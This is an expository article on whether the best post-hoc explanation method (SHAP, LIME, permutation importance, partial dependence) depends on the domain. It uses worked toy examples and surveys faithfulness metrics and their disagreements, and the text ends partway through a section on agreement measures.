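# Does the best post-hoc explanation method depend on the domain? Comparisons of SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence

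## What do SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence compute?

A post-hoc explanation method describes how a trained machine-learning model uses its input variables, which are called features. The model might be a collection of decision trees that predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure, or a neural network that labels photographs. The method treats the model as a black box, a function that takes feature values and returns a prediction. Four such methods are widely used. SHAP and LIME produce an attribution, a list with one number per feature, for a single prediction. Permutation importance gives one number per feature for the whole model, and partial dependence gives one curve per feature.

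These methods can rank the same features differently, so a practitioner has to choose among them and would like to know whether a good choice on one problem remains good on the next. People usually ask whether the best method depends on the domain, but "domain" has at least four meanings. It can mean a field of application, as in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023), which takes a case study from the biomedical domain. It can loosely mean a single dataset. It can also mean the data type (tables, images, text or time series). In mathematical work it means the set of possible inputs to a function, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses it this way when contrasting models that accept any real numbers with models that accept only zeros and ones.

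Datasets can differ even when they share a field and a data type. For example, one credit dataset may have ten nearly independent features and another may have fifty correlated ones. If the best method differed between them, that would show that it depends on the dataset, but not whether it differs between credit and medicine.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ can illustrate what each method computes. The two features are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The output is 0 at (0,0) and (0,1), 2 at (1,0), and 6 at (1,1), so the average prediction is 2. The second feature affects the output only when the first equals 1.

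### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, which is the best guess when no feature is known. It then reveals the chosen input's features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Because the size of a change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

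Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and M for the number of features. The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

At the input (1,1) in the example, v is 2 with nothing known, 4 with x₁ known, 3 with x₂ known, and 6 with both known. Revealing x₁ raises the expectation by 2 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so the value for x₁ is their average, 2.5. For x₂ the increases are 1 and 2, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to 4, the difference between this prediction (6) and the average prediction (2).

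Lundberg and Lee call this summing property local accuracy, and they pair it with two others. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of the other features, the feature's attribution does not fall. They show that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. However, the theorem takes the function v as given, and a later part of this section discusses how much freedom there is in choosing v.

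An exact calculation needs v for all 2^M subsets of features, so practical versions take shortcuts. Shapley value sampling averages over a random selection of orderings. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear regression to the values of v, weighted so that its coefficients are the Shapley values. In the example, the regression must equal 2 when no feature is known and 6 when both are. Its best fit to the two remaining values, 4 and 3, again gives coefficients of 2.5 and 1.5.

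All of this explains a single prediction, so it is a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model over a whole population of inputs. Analysts commonly turn SHAP into a global explanation by averaging the absolute values of many local attributions. In the example, averaging over the four inputs gives 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The averages don't show how the attributions vary between inputs. At (1,0), the SHAP values are 1.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, because learning that x₂ is 0 lowers the expected prediction as much as learning that x₁ is 1 raises it.

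### LIME

LIME explains a prediction with a second, simpler model that imitates the black box near the input in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by describing the input in terms a person can read, such as the presence or absence of each word in a document or of each patch in a photograph. LIME then proceeds as follows:

1. It creates altered copies of the input by switching off randomly chosen words or patches.
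2. It queries the black box at each copy and records the prediction.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually linear, to the weighted predictions and reports the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² ).

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is that copy written as ones and zeros that mark which parts are present or absent. D is a distance, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity. In the linear version, Ω limits the explanation to at most K features. A statistical procedure called the lasso picks them, and weighted least squares then sets their coefficients.

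Suppose a linear surrogate for the example keeps both features and gives the four possible inputs equal weight. Its slopes are 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and its intercept is −1. It predicts 5 at (1,1), but the true output is 6. No linear model can do better over all four points, because the term 4x₁x₂ is not a sum of separate contributions from x₁ and x₂.

With the model and input fixed, narrowing the neighbourhood concentrates the weight around (1,1) and changes the slopes. If a point one step away has weight w relative to the input, the exponential formula gives the point two steps away a weight of w², and the slopes are 6 − 4w/(1 + w) and 4 − 4w/(1 + w). A neighbourhood of width σ = 1 makes w about 0.37 and the slopes about 4.9 and 2.9. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the slopes approach 6 and 4, which are the drops in the prediction when x₁ alone or x₂ alone goes from 1 to 0.

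LIME and KernelSHAP are thus closely related, since both fit a weighted linear model to the black box. Han and colleagues place them in a larger family of local approximations. The two methods use different weights, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's heuristic weights do not recover Shapley values. LIME's coefficients therefore need not add up to the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. For example, the limiting slopes of 6 and 4 sum to 10, but the gap is 4.

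Ribeiro and colleagues stress that an explanation can be faithful to the model near one input without being faithful to it overall. A feature can matter a great deal overall and very little in a particular case, or the reverse. For a wider view, they propose showing the user a small set of predictions with their explanations, chosen to cover the model's behaviour. The user still has to infer the general picture from these local explanations.

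### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy falls when one feature no longer carries information. Unlike the other methods, which need only the model and some inputs, it also needs the true outcomes and a measure of error.

Breiman devised permutation importance for forests of decision trees in *Random Forests* (2001). Each tree trains on a random part of the data, so some examples are left out of its training. For each tree, the procedure shuffles one feature's values among the left-out examples and runs those examples through the tree. It then collects the votes of all the trees. The feature's importance is the percentage increase in the share of wrong classifications.

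Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the idea to any model by shuffling the inputs to the model as a whole, and they name the quantity model reliance. Their estimator replaces a single random shuffle with an average over all pairs of rows: it takes the feature of interest from one row and everything else, including the outcome, from another. They define reliance mainly as a ratio,

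reliance = error with the feature switched / original error,

so that a value of 2 means the error doubles and a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature at all. Values below 1 can occur, for instance when a model has the direction of a relationship backwards and does worse with the real feature than with a scrambled one. Fisher and colleagues also allow a difference in place of the ratio.

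If the true outcomes equal f exactly, the original error is zero and the ratio is undefined, so this example uses the difference. Replacing x₁ with an independent draw changes its value half the time. When it does, the prediction moves by 2 if x₂ is 0 and by 6 if x₂ is 1, so the squared error is 4 or 36, with an average of 20. The importance of x₁ is half of that, 10. Changing x₂ moves the prediction by 4 when x₁ is 1 and has no effect when x₁ is 0, so the squared error after a change averages 8 and the importance of x₂ is 4.

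Permutation importance measures how much a fixed model relies on a feature, not how well a new model would perform if trained without it. In Breiman's diabetes data, shuffling ranked variable 2 as by far the most important and variable 8 as second. But a forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. So although the original forest relied on variable 8, a new forest could have been nearly as accurate without it.

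### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence replaces the single number with a curve. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, presented it among a set of tools for interpreting boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees. To find its height at a value t of feature j, the procedure sets feature j to t in every row of the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions:

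PDⱼ(t) = (1/n) Σ f(t, the other features of row i).

Repeating this over a grid of values traces the curve. The curve is a global explanation that shows the direction and shape of an effect, which a single importance number cannot.

In the example, the curve for x₁ rises from 0 to 4, and the curve for x₂ rises from 1 to 3. The second rise averages an increase of 4 when x₁ is 1 and no increase when x₁ is 0. Friedman shows that the curve fully describes a feature's influence when its effect either adds to the effects of the other features or multiplies them. In the example the effects multiply, since f = x₁(2 + 4x₂), so multiplying the two curves and dividing by the average prediction of 2 recovers f exactly. Adding the curves and subtracting 2 gives 5 at (1,1) instead of 6. But neither curve on its own shows whether to add or multiply.

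Accumulated local effects, or ALE, is a variant of partial dependence for features that depend on one another. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, divides the range of a feature into short intervals. For each row whose value falls in an interval, the method subtracts the prediction at the interval's lower edge from the prediction at its upper edge, keeping the row's other features unchanged. It averages these differences within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. With K intervals and n rows, this takes 2n queries of the model, while a partial dependence curve on a grid of K values takes K × n, or 25 times as many when K = 50.

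In the example, where the features are independent, an ALE curve taken over the single step from 0 to 1 rises by 4 for x₁ and by 2 for x₂, as does the partial dependence curve. The two methods give different results when the features are dependent.

### Different quantities from one function

Side by side, the results for f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ look like this:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | What the number measures |
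|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP at (1,1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | Share of the gap between this prediction, 6, and the average, 2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 2 | 1 | Typical size of that share over all inputs |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 4 | 2 | Slope of the best straight-line fit to all four points |
| Linear surrogate, weight concentrated at (1,1) | 6 | 4 | Drop in this prediction when one feature alone goes to 0 |
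| Permutation importance | 10 | 4 | Rise in average squared error |
| Partial dependence | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | Average prediction at each value of the feature |

All of these numbers are correct. SHAP divides up one prediction, so its values are in the units of the prediction and sum to a known total. Permutation importance is in squared units, and it ranks a feature with occasional large effects above one with frequent small effects. A bank customer who wants to know why one application failed can't use the permutation scores of 10 and 4, and an engineer deciding which sensor must be most accurate would learn little from the SHAP values of 2.5 and 1.5.

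x₁ ranks first in every row of the table partly because of the choice of input. Around (1,0), a tightly concentrated surrogate has slopes of 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. Switching x₂ on would raise the prediction from 2 to 6, while switching x₁ off would lower it only from 2 to 0. Permutation importance and partial dependence still rank x₁ first because they do not refer to any particular input. The methods measure different quantities, so this reversal is not evidence that either method failed.

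### Filling in a feature that is missing

SHAP needs the model's expected prediction when some features are unknown, but most models cannot run with blanks in their input. The method has to put something there. One option, marginal filling, draws the missing values from the overall data and ignores the values of the known features. The other, conditional filling, draws them only from data consistent with what is known. If a patient's weight is known to be 120 kilograms and height is missing, marginal filling uses the heights of all patients, and conditional filling uses the heights of patients who weigh about 120 kilograms. In symbols,

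marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a third option, inserting one fixed reference value, and calls the choice of v often the most consequential decision in Shapley-based attribution. Marginal and conditional filling agree in general only when the features are independent, which is why the choice between them did not come up in the first example.

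It does come up in a second example, which *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses to argue for marginal filling. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. At the input (1,1), the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 0.5.

Under marginal filling, knowing x₂ does not affect which values of x₁ go into the model, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5 until x₁ is known and then rises to 1. SHAP therefore gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Under conditional filling, knowing that x₂ is 1 means x₁ must also be 1, so whichever feature comes first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so each receives 0.25.

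Both pairs of numbers satisfy local accuracy and follow the Shapley formula, but Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result a flaw because it credits a feature that the model never uses. Their argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are related in the world, so measuring the effect of one input means setting that input and leaving the distribution of the others alone, which is what marginal filling does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation that assumes independent features. On Janzing and colleagues' account, the approximation was right and the definition was wrong, so efforts to approximate the conditional version more closely were a step backwards.

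Others disagree. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work in which marginal values gave incorrect explanations when features were highly correlated, and proposes another version that follows real-world causal relations among the features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right form of filling depends on the application. An attribution can be true to the model, crediting only the features that the model's formula uses, or true to the data, respecting the way features occur together. An auditor checking whether a lending model takes postcode as a direct input would want x₂ to score zero in the example. A biologist who wants to know which of two proteins that always rise together carry information about a disease may prefer to see the credit split. Choosing by application seems more sensible, though *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic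 Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

The other methods also depend on this choice, though it is easier to overlook there. The height of a partial dependence curve at the value t is the marginal v(S) for a single known feature. In the first example, the height at x₁ = 1 is 4, the same value used in the SHAP calculation. Friedman considered the conditional alternative and rejected it because the curve would also include effects due solely to associations between features. In the copied-feature example, the partial dependence curve for x₂ is flat, while the conditional curve rises from 0 to 1. Permutation importance also fills in values marginally, since shuffled values come from the overall data. It gives x₁ an importance of 0.5 and x₂ an importance of 0. Salih and colleagues note that LIME also treats the features as if they were independent.

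### Queries at inputs that never occur

Marginal filling can query the model at inputs that never occur. In the copied-feature example, only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, but computing the marginal v for a known x₁ = 1 also requires the model's output at (1,0). Shuffling x₁ across the rows also produces (1,0) and (0,1). Impossible rows may be less obvious in medical data. Salih and colleagues trained models to detect past heart attacks in 1,500 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and many of their ten features were correlated, including high cholesterol and body mass index. Sampling each missing feature independently of the rest can therefore produce combinations of values unlike those of any real patient.

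The formula f = x₁ gives a sensible value at (1,0), but a trained model may not, because nothing in its training data constrained its output there. For example, the model g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) gives the same predictions as f wherever the two features are equal, so no test on real data could distinguish them. For a linear model, marginal SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, which gives 5.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂ at (1,1). Shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 60.5, compared with 0.5 for f. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. Marginal filling is therefore useful to someone studying the formula, because it exposes the difference between f and g, but its large numbers describe behaviour that no real case could trigger, which makes them less useful for explaining real predictions.

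Apley demonstrates the problem with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. The outcome was x₁ + x₂², so the true effect of x₁ was a straight line. Apley fitted a decision tree with 100 end points, about the best size according to cross-validation. At a small value such as x₁ = 0.2, the partial dependence calculation pairs 0.2 with every x₂ in the data, including large values that never occur with it. The tree's predictions for those unrealistic pairs were far too high, which made the partial dependence curve too high as well. The ALE curve stayed close to the true line. In a second experiment, Apley added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but on many of the datasets the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

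Plain conditional averaging would also have avoided the empty corner, but with the drawback Friedman had identified. Because x₁ and x₂ are so closely related, the conditional curve for x₁ also includes the effect of x₂², and Apley's conditional curves for the two features were nearly alike. ALE avoids this problem because it averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves. Moving a row from one edge of a short x₁ interval to the other doesn't change its x₂, so the x₂² term cancels in the subtraction, and the move is short enough to keep the row near real data.

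When features interact, ALE curves still depend on how the features occur together. For f = x₁x₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, each feature's partial dependence curve is flat at zero, while its ALE curve is a parabola proportional to ρ(x² − 1). Apley finds it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises against reading single-feature curves in isolation when an interaction is this strong.

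## How is an explanation method scored, and does the score decide the winner?

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether SHAP explains a dataset better than LIME. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) collected 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics for explanations, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Many of these metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. The metrics below mostly score an attribution for a single prediction, so they can compare SHAP with LIME directly. Partial dependence and permutation importance do not produce such attributions, so their output would need some conversion before these metrics could score it.

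### Agreement with a known answer

The simplest test uses a model whose correct explanation is known in advance. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, do this with linear models, taking the correct attribution for a feature to be its coefficient times its value. A score then compares the explanation with that answer. Feature agreement, for example, looks at the k highest-ranked features on each side:

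feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes variants that also compare the signs of the features or their order.

The choice of correct answer to score explanations against can determine which method wins. For example, in the model f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, ranking features by coefficient puts a first (3 against 1), while ranking them by coefficient times value puts b first (10 against 3). Both rankings are reasonable, since a one-unit change in a has more effect but b contributes more to the current prediction. A LIME surrogate fitted to the raw feature values recovers the coefficients and so matches the first ranking, while SHAP with zero as its reference value matches the second.

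A different problem arises when the correct answer is taken from the data rather than from the model. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe a dataset whose labels depend only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could predict accurately from C and D alone, and an explanation that correctly named those features would then receive a lower score. To prevent this, their benchmark generates points in well-separated clusters, with independent features inside each cluster and a separate list of relevant features for each. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must rely on the listed features. However, making features independent within clusters also removes much of the dependence that makes explanation difficult in practice.

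### Removing features

Most real models have no known answer, so the usual alternative is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how the prediction changes. Let s be the model's score for the class it predicted, and R the set of top-ranked features. Two common metrics, first designed for text, are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept).

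A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, which means the prediction depended on R, and low on sufficiency, which means R alone nearly reproduces the prediction.

Deletion and insertion go through the whole ranking one feature at a time. Deletion replaces the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and adds up the model's scores along the way. A low total is good because it means the score fell early. Insertion starts from a blank input and restores features in the same order, so a high total is good. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) makes small random changes to the top k features and averages the absolute change in the prediction.

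All of these metrics use only the order of the features, so an explanation with the right order gets a perfect score even if its magnitudes are far off. Faithfulness correlation does use the magnitudes. It picks many random subsets of features, replaces the features in each subset with fixed values, and correlates the drop in the model's score with the sum of the subset's attributions. But the correlation stays the same if every attribution is ten times too small. This helps LIME, whose coefficients are often too small because its fitting procedure shrinks them towards zero.

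### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, does penalise errors of scale. It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how much the output will fall when the input changes by a random amount I, and measures the squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ].

Lower infidelity is better, but the result depends on which input changes, I, the tester chooses. In the earlier example, f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ at the input (1,1), SHAP gives 2.5 and 1.5, and a tightly concentrated linear surrogate gives 6 and 4. If the tester switches off one feature at a time, the true drops are 6 and 4, so the surrogate has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 9.25. If the tester switches off both features together, the true drop is 6. The surrogate predicts a drop of 10, for a squared error of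 16, while SHAP predicts 4, for a squared error of 4. SHAP therefore scores better on the second test, although the model, input and formula are the same.

Yeh and colleagues prove more general versions of this. If the perturbation I is a tiny change to one feature, the best explanation is the gradient, the model's slope in each feature. If I sets one feature to zero, the best is occlusion, which reports the drop in the model's output when each feature is removed alone. If I removes subsets of features, weighted as in KernelSHAP, the best is the Shapley value. The choice of perturbation therefore determines which method wins, a link that Han and colleagues later tested by experiment.

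In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a case in which three metrics produce three different winners. The model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all are on. One metric, infidelity, switches off one feature at a time, and the other two use each explanation's top two features.

| Explanation | Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
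|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A gives the exact drop in the score when each feature is turned off alone. But with only its top two features on, the score is just 1 out of 20, compared with 7 for B's top two. Turning off C's top two together lowers the score the most.

Such reversals also occur outside constructed cases. Sarpong and Commey cite tests in which the top method on one metric often came last on another. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a variance-based rival to SHAP. In its tests, KernelSHAP often came first on one faithfulness metric, faithfulness correlation, while the new method led on another, monotonicity correlation.

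### Sensitivity, complexity and sparseness

Some metrics do not measure faithfulness at all. Max-sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues, measures stability under small input changes. It is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect sensitivity score of zero, even if it is unrelated to the model. The metric also favours explanations that report slopes over those that report contributions. In a linear model, the slopes are constant but SHAP values change with the feature values, so SHAP scores worse even when it is exactly right. Random sampling in LIME or KernelSHAP adds further variation. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing, which averages explanations over nearby inputs, can improve both sensitivity and faithfulness.

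Complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated an attribution is. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the total:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|.

Complexity is zero when one feature has all the credit and highest when every feature has an equal share. Sparseness applies the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, to the same numbers. Short explanations are easier to read but can be wrong. In the two-feature example, SHAP's values of 2.5 and 1.5 have a complexity of 0.66. An explanation that gave all the credit to x₂ would score 0, the best possible, although x₁ matters more at that input. LIME can limit an explanation to K features, which gives it an advantage on both metrics.

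### Retraining after removal

Like marginal filling, a removal test can give the model unrealistic inputs, so the model's score may fall because the input is strange rather than because useful information is missing. Remove-and-retrain tests, the best known of which is ROAR, address this by removing the top-ranked features from every example, training a new model on what remains, and measuring how much accuracy falls. A larger fall is taken to mean a better explanation.

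This changes the question, because a new model can use features that the old one ignored. Suppose the outcome and the model are both x₁ + 0.2x₃. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, x₂ is a copy of x₁, and x₃ is independent of both. At (1,1,1), SHAP with marginal filling gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ values of 0.5, 0 and 0.1, while SHAP with conditional filling gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. The test removes the top two features in each case.

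- **Without retraining**, setting removed features to zero, marginal SHAP wins. Removing x₁ and x₃ lowers the prediction from 1.2 to 0, while removing x₁ and x₂ lowers it only to 0.2.
- **With retraining**, conditional SHAP wins. Once x₁ and x₃ are gone, a new model can use x₂ and has a mean squared error of just 0.01. Once x₁ and x₂ are gone, the error is 0.25.

So retraining favours explanations that find all the information in the data, including duplicates. Someone auditing a fixed model has reason to prefer the first test. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness metrics because it intervenes on the model itself.

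### The value that replaces a removed feature

Like SHAP, removal tests must replace a removed feature with some value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how much this replacement value, called the baseline, affects the ranking of attribution methods for images. They used 11 baselines, including black pixels, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. Their main model was ResNet50, a neural network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

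Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. The ranking changed so much with the baseline that they consider the test unreliable for comparing methods. The insertion ranking, based on 14,000 explanations, was much steadier. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The steadiness may therefore reflect how the network handles unusual images more than it reflects the explanations. On a second type of network, a vision transformer, they tested nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking was again unstable, and the insertion ranking was less steady than on the first network. They show the changes of rank in charts but give no rank correlation, so the effect is hard to compare with those in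 other studies.

They also analyse a linear model, where the cause is easier to see. When the baseline is zero, removing a feature takes away its coefficient times its value, so methods that rank by that product get the best deletion score. When the baseline adds noise to the feature, only the coefficient matters. In the earlier example, f = 3a + b at a = 1 and b = 10, a zero baseline makes it best to remove b first. If noise instead lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, it is best to remove a first, because that lowers the prediction by 1.5 and not 0.5. (The published proof uses noise that raises each feature on average, which would reverse the best order, but the order still depends only on the coefficients.)

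No standard baseline avoided the problem. Those that removed the most information also produced the least realistic images, and ResNet50 assigned classes with high confidence to several images containing only the baseline. Filling the gap with a generated background can also fail. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the removed snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image optimised to produce almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping images realistic, but a separate image has to be optimised for each network.

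The same difficulty arises with tabular data. Barr and colleagues explained a neural network trained on a spam dataset with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual input. They used PGI to compare several choices of reference. References from the opposite class scored best with up to 11 features perturbed, a sample of the training data scored best with 12 to 41, and the median of each feature scored best with more than 41. The order changed again when the Gaussian noise in the test was replaced with values drawn from the data. Under Gaussian noise, a set of random attributions scored better than the explanations that used the median.

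### Damaging explanations on purpose

If metrics disagree, one way to check them is to score two explanations with each metric and see whether the one known to be better ranks higher. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* by damaging explanations by known amounts. They were comparing their own metric with five established ones, so they had an interest in the outcome.

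Their metric measures how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions. For partial dependence and ALE, it takes the height of each feature's curve at the feature's value, adds the heights together, and adjusts the overall level. For SHAP and LIME, it first turns the attributions into curves by averaging them within 20 bins of each feature. The score is R² on unseen data, where 1 means perfect reproduction and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Selbæk and Hammer also used it to compare the four explainers.

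The damage test used 13 real tabular datasets, four types of model and 20 random splits of each dataset. Three versions of the test added noise to the curves, with a standard deviation 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve itself. A fourth shuffled each curve's values, which kept the sizes of the effects but attached them to the wrong feature values. The table shows how often each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one; guessing would give 50%.

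| Metric | Mean | Shuffled | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 96.7% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

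Selbæk and Hammer's own metric performed worse than faithfulness correlation on average and beat it on only 3 of the 13 datasets, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.371). They acknowledge that the test may have favored their metric, because the test damaged curves and the metric is built from curves.

Infidelity usually detected noise but scored the shuffled explanation as better than the original in about 65% of cases. Selbæk and Hammer explain that infidelity responds mostly to the size of attributions, which shuffling doesn't change. Their use of small Gaussian noise to perturb inputs may also have contributed, because the effect of a small change is best predicted by a slope. SHAP and partial dependence describe contributions, which can be correct and still predict that effect badly.

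Complexity and sparseness gave the damaged explanation the better score about two-thirds of the time. Noise tends to inflate the attribution of whichever feature it hits, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Max-sensitivity did well, but probably because noise and shuffling both make curves jagged. Flattening every curve to zero would destroy the explanation yet give it a perfect max-sensitivity score.

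Selbæk and Hammer also checked whether their metric ranks explanation methods in the same order as the other metrics. They calculated rank correlations across the pooled results, and separately among the four explainers for the same dataset, model and split.

| Established metric | Pooled correlation | Correlation for the same dataset, model and split |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
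| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |

The second column matters more to someone choosing an explainer. Even its highest value, 0.452, is low enough for the winner to change. With four methods, a rank correlation of 0.4 can mean that the third-placed method has moved to first and the two above it have each dropped a place. So two metrics that both detect damage almost perfectly can still rank different intact explanations first.

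### When the winner changes

Metrics sometimes disagree because they serve different purposes. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which list the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to an applicant's risk score when they occur together but nothing separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. A test that corrects one factor at a time assigns the full 4 to both credit history and card use, because correcting either one would help the applicant more than any other single correction. But if either problem alone were enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting just one would not lower the score, and the same test would assign zero to both.

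If SHAP wins in one study and LIME in another, the difference may come from the datasets, the metrics, or a setting such as the baseline or the number of features removed. Only a comparison that keeps the metric and its settings fixed can attribute the difference to the datasets. Even then, the same setting can mean different things on different datasets. Removing five features removes half of a ten-feature table but only a tenth of a fifty-feature one. Similarly, a baseline of zero is an ordinary value for a count of missed payments but impossible for a living patient's blood pressure.

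## Do the methods agree about the same model?

To measure whether two methods agree, a researcher only has to run both on the same prediction and compare the outputs, so agreement is easy to study on real models. Judging which explanation is better is a separate task that requires comparing each one with a known answer or with the model's behaviour. Two explanations that agree can both be wrong. In the first example, SHAP and a tightly concentrated linear surrogate disagreed at the input (1,0), although both were right.

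### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what they count as a disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one said different top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score. Almost none cared about the sizes of the numbers assigned to features, which 24 of the 25 said are not comparable across methods.

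Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. One is feature agreement, the overlap between two top-k lists described earlier. To see how the others differ from it, suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 0.5 |
| Debt | −4 | 0.6 |
| Savings | 3 | 0.9 |
| Age | 2 | 0.2 |
| Postcode | −1 | −0.1 |

Ranked by size and ignoring sign, A's order is income, debt, savings, age, postcode. B's order is savings, debt, income, age, postcode. With k = 3 for the first four measures, the scores are:

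| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-3 lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also hold the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 0/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 7/10 |
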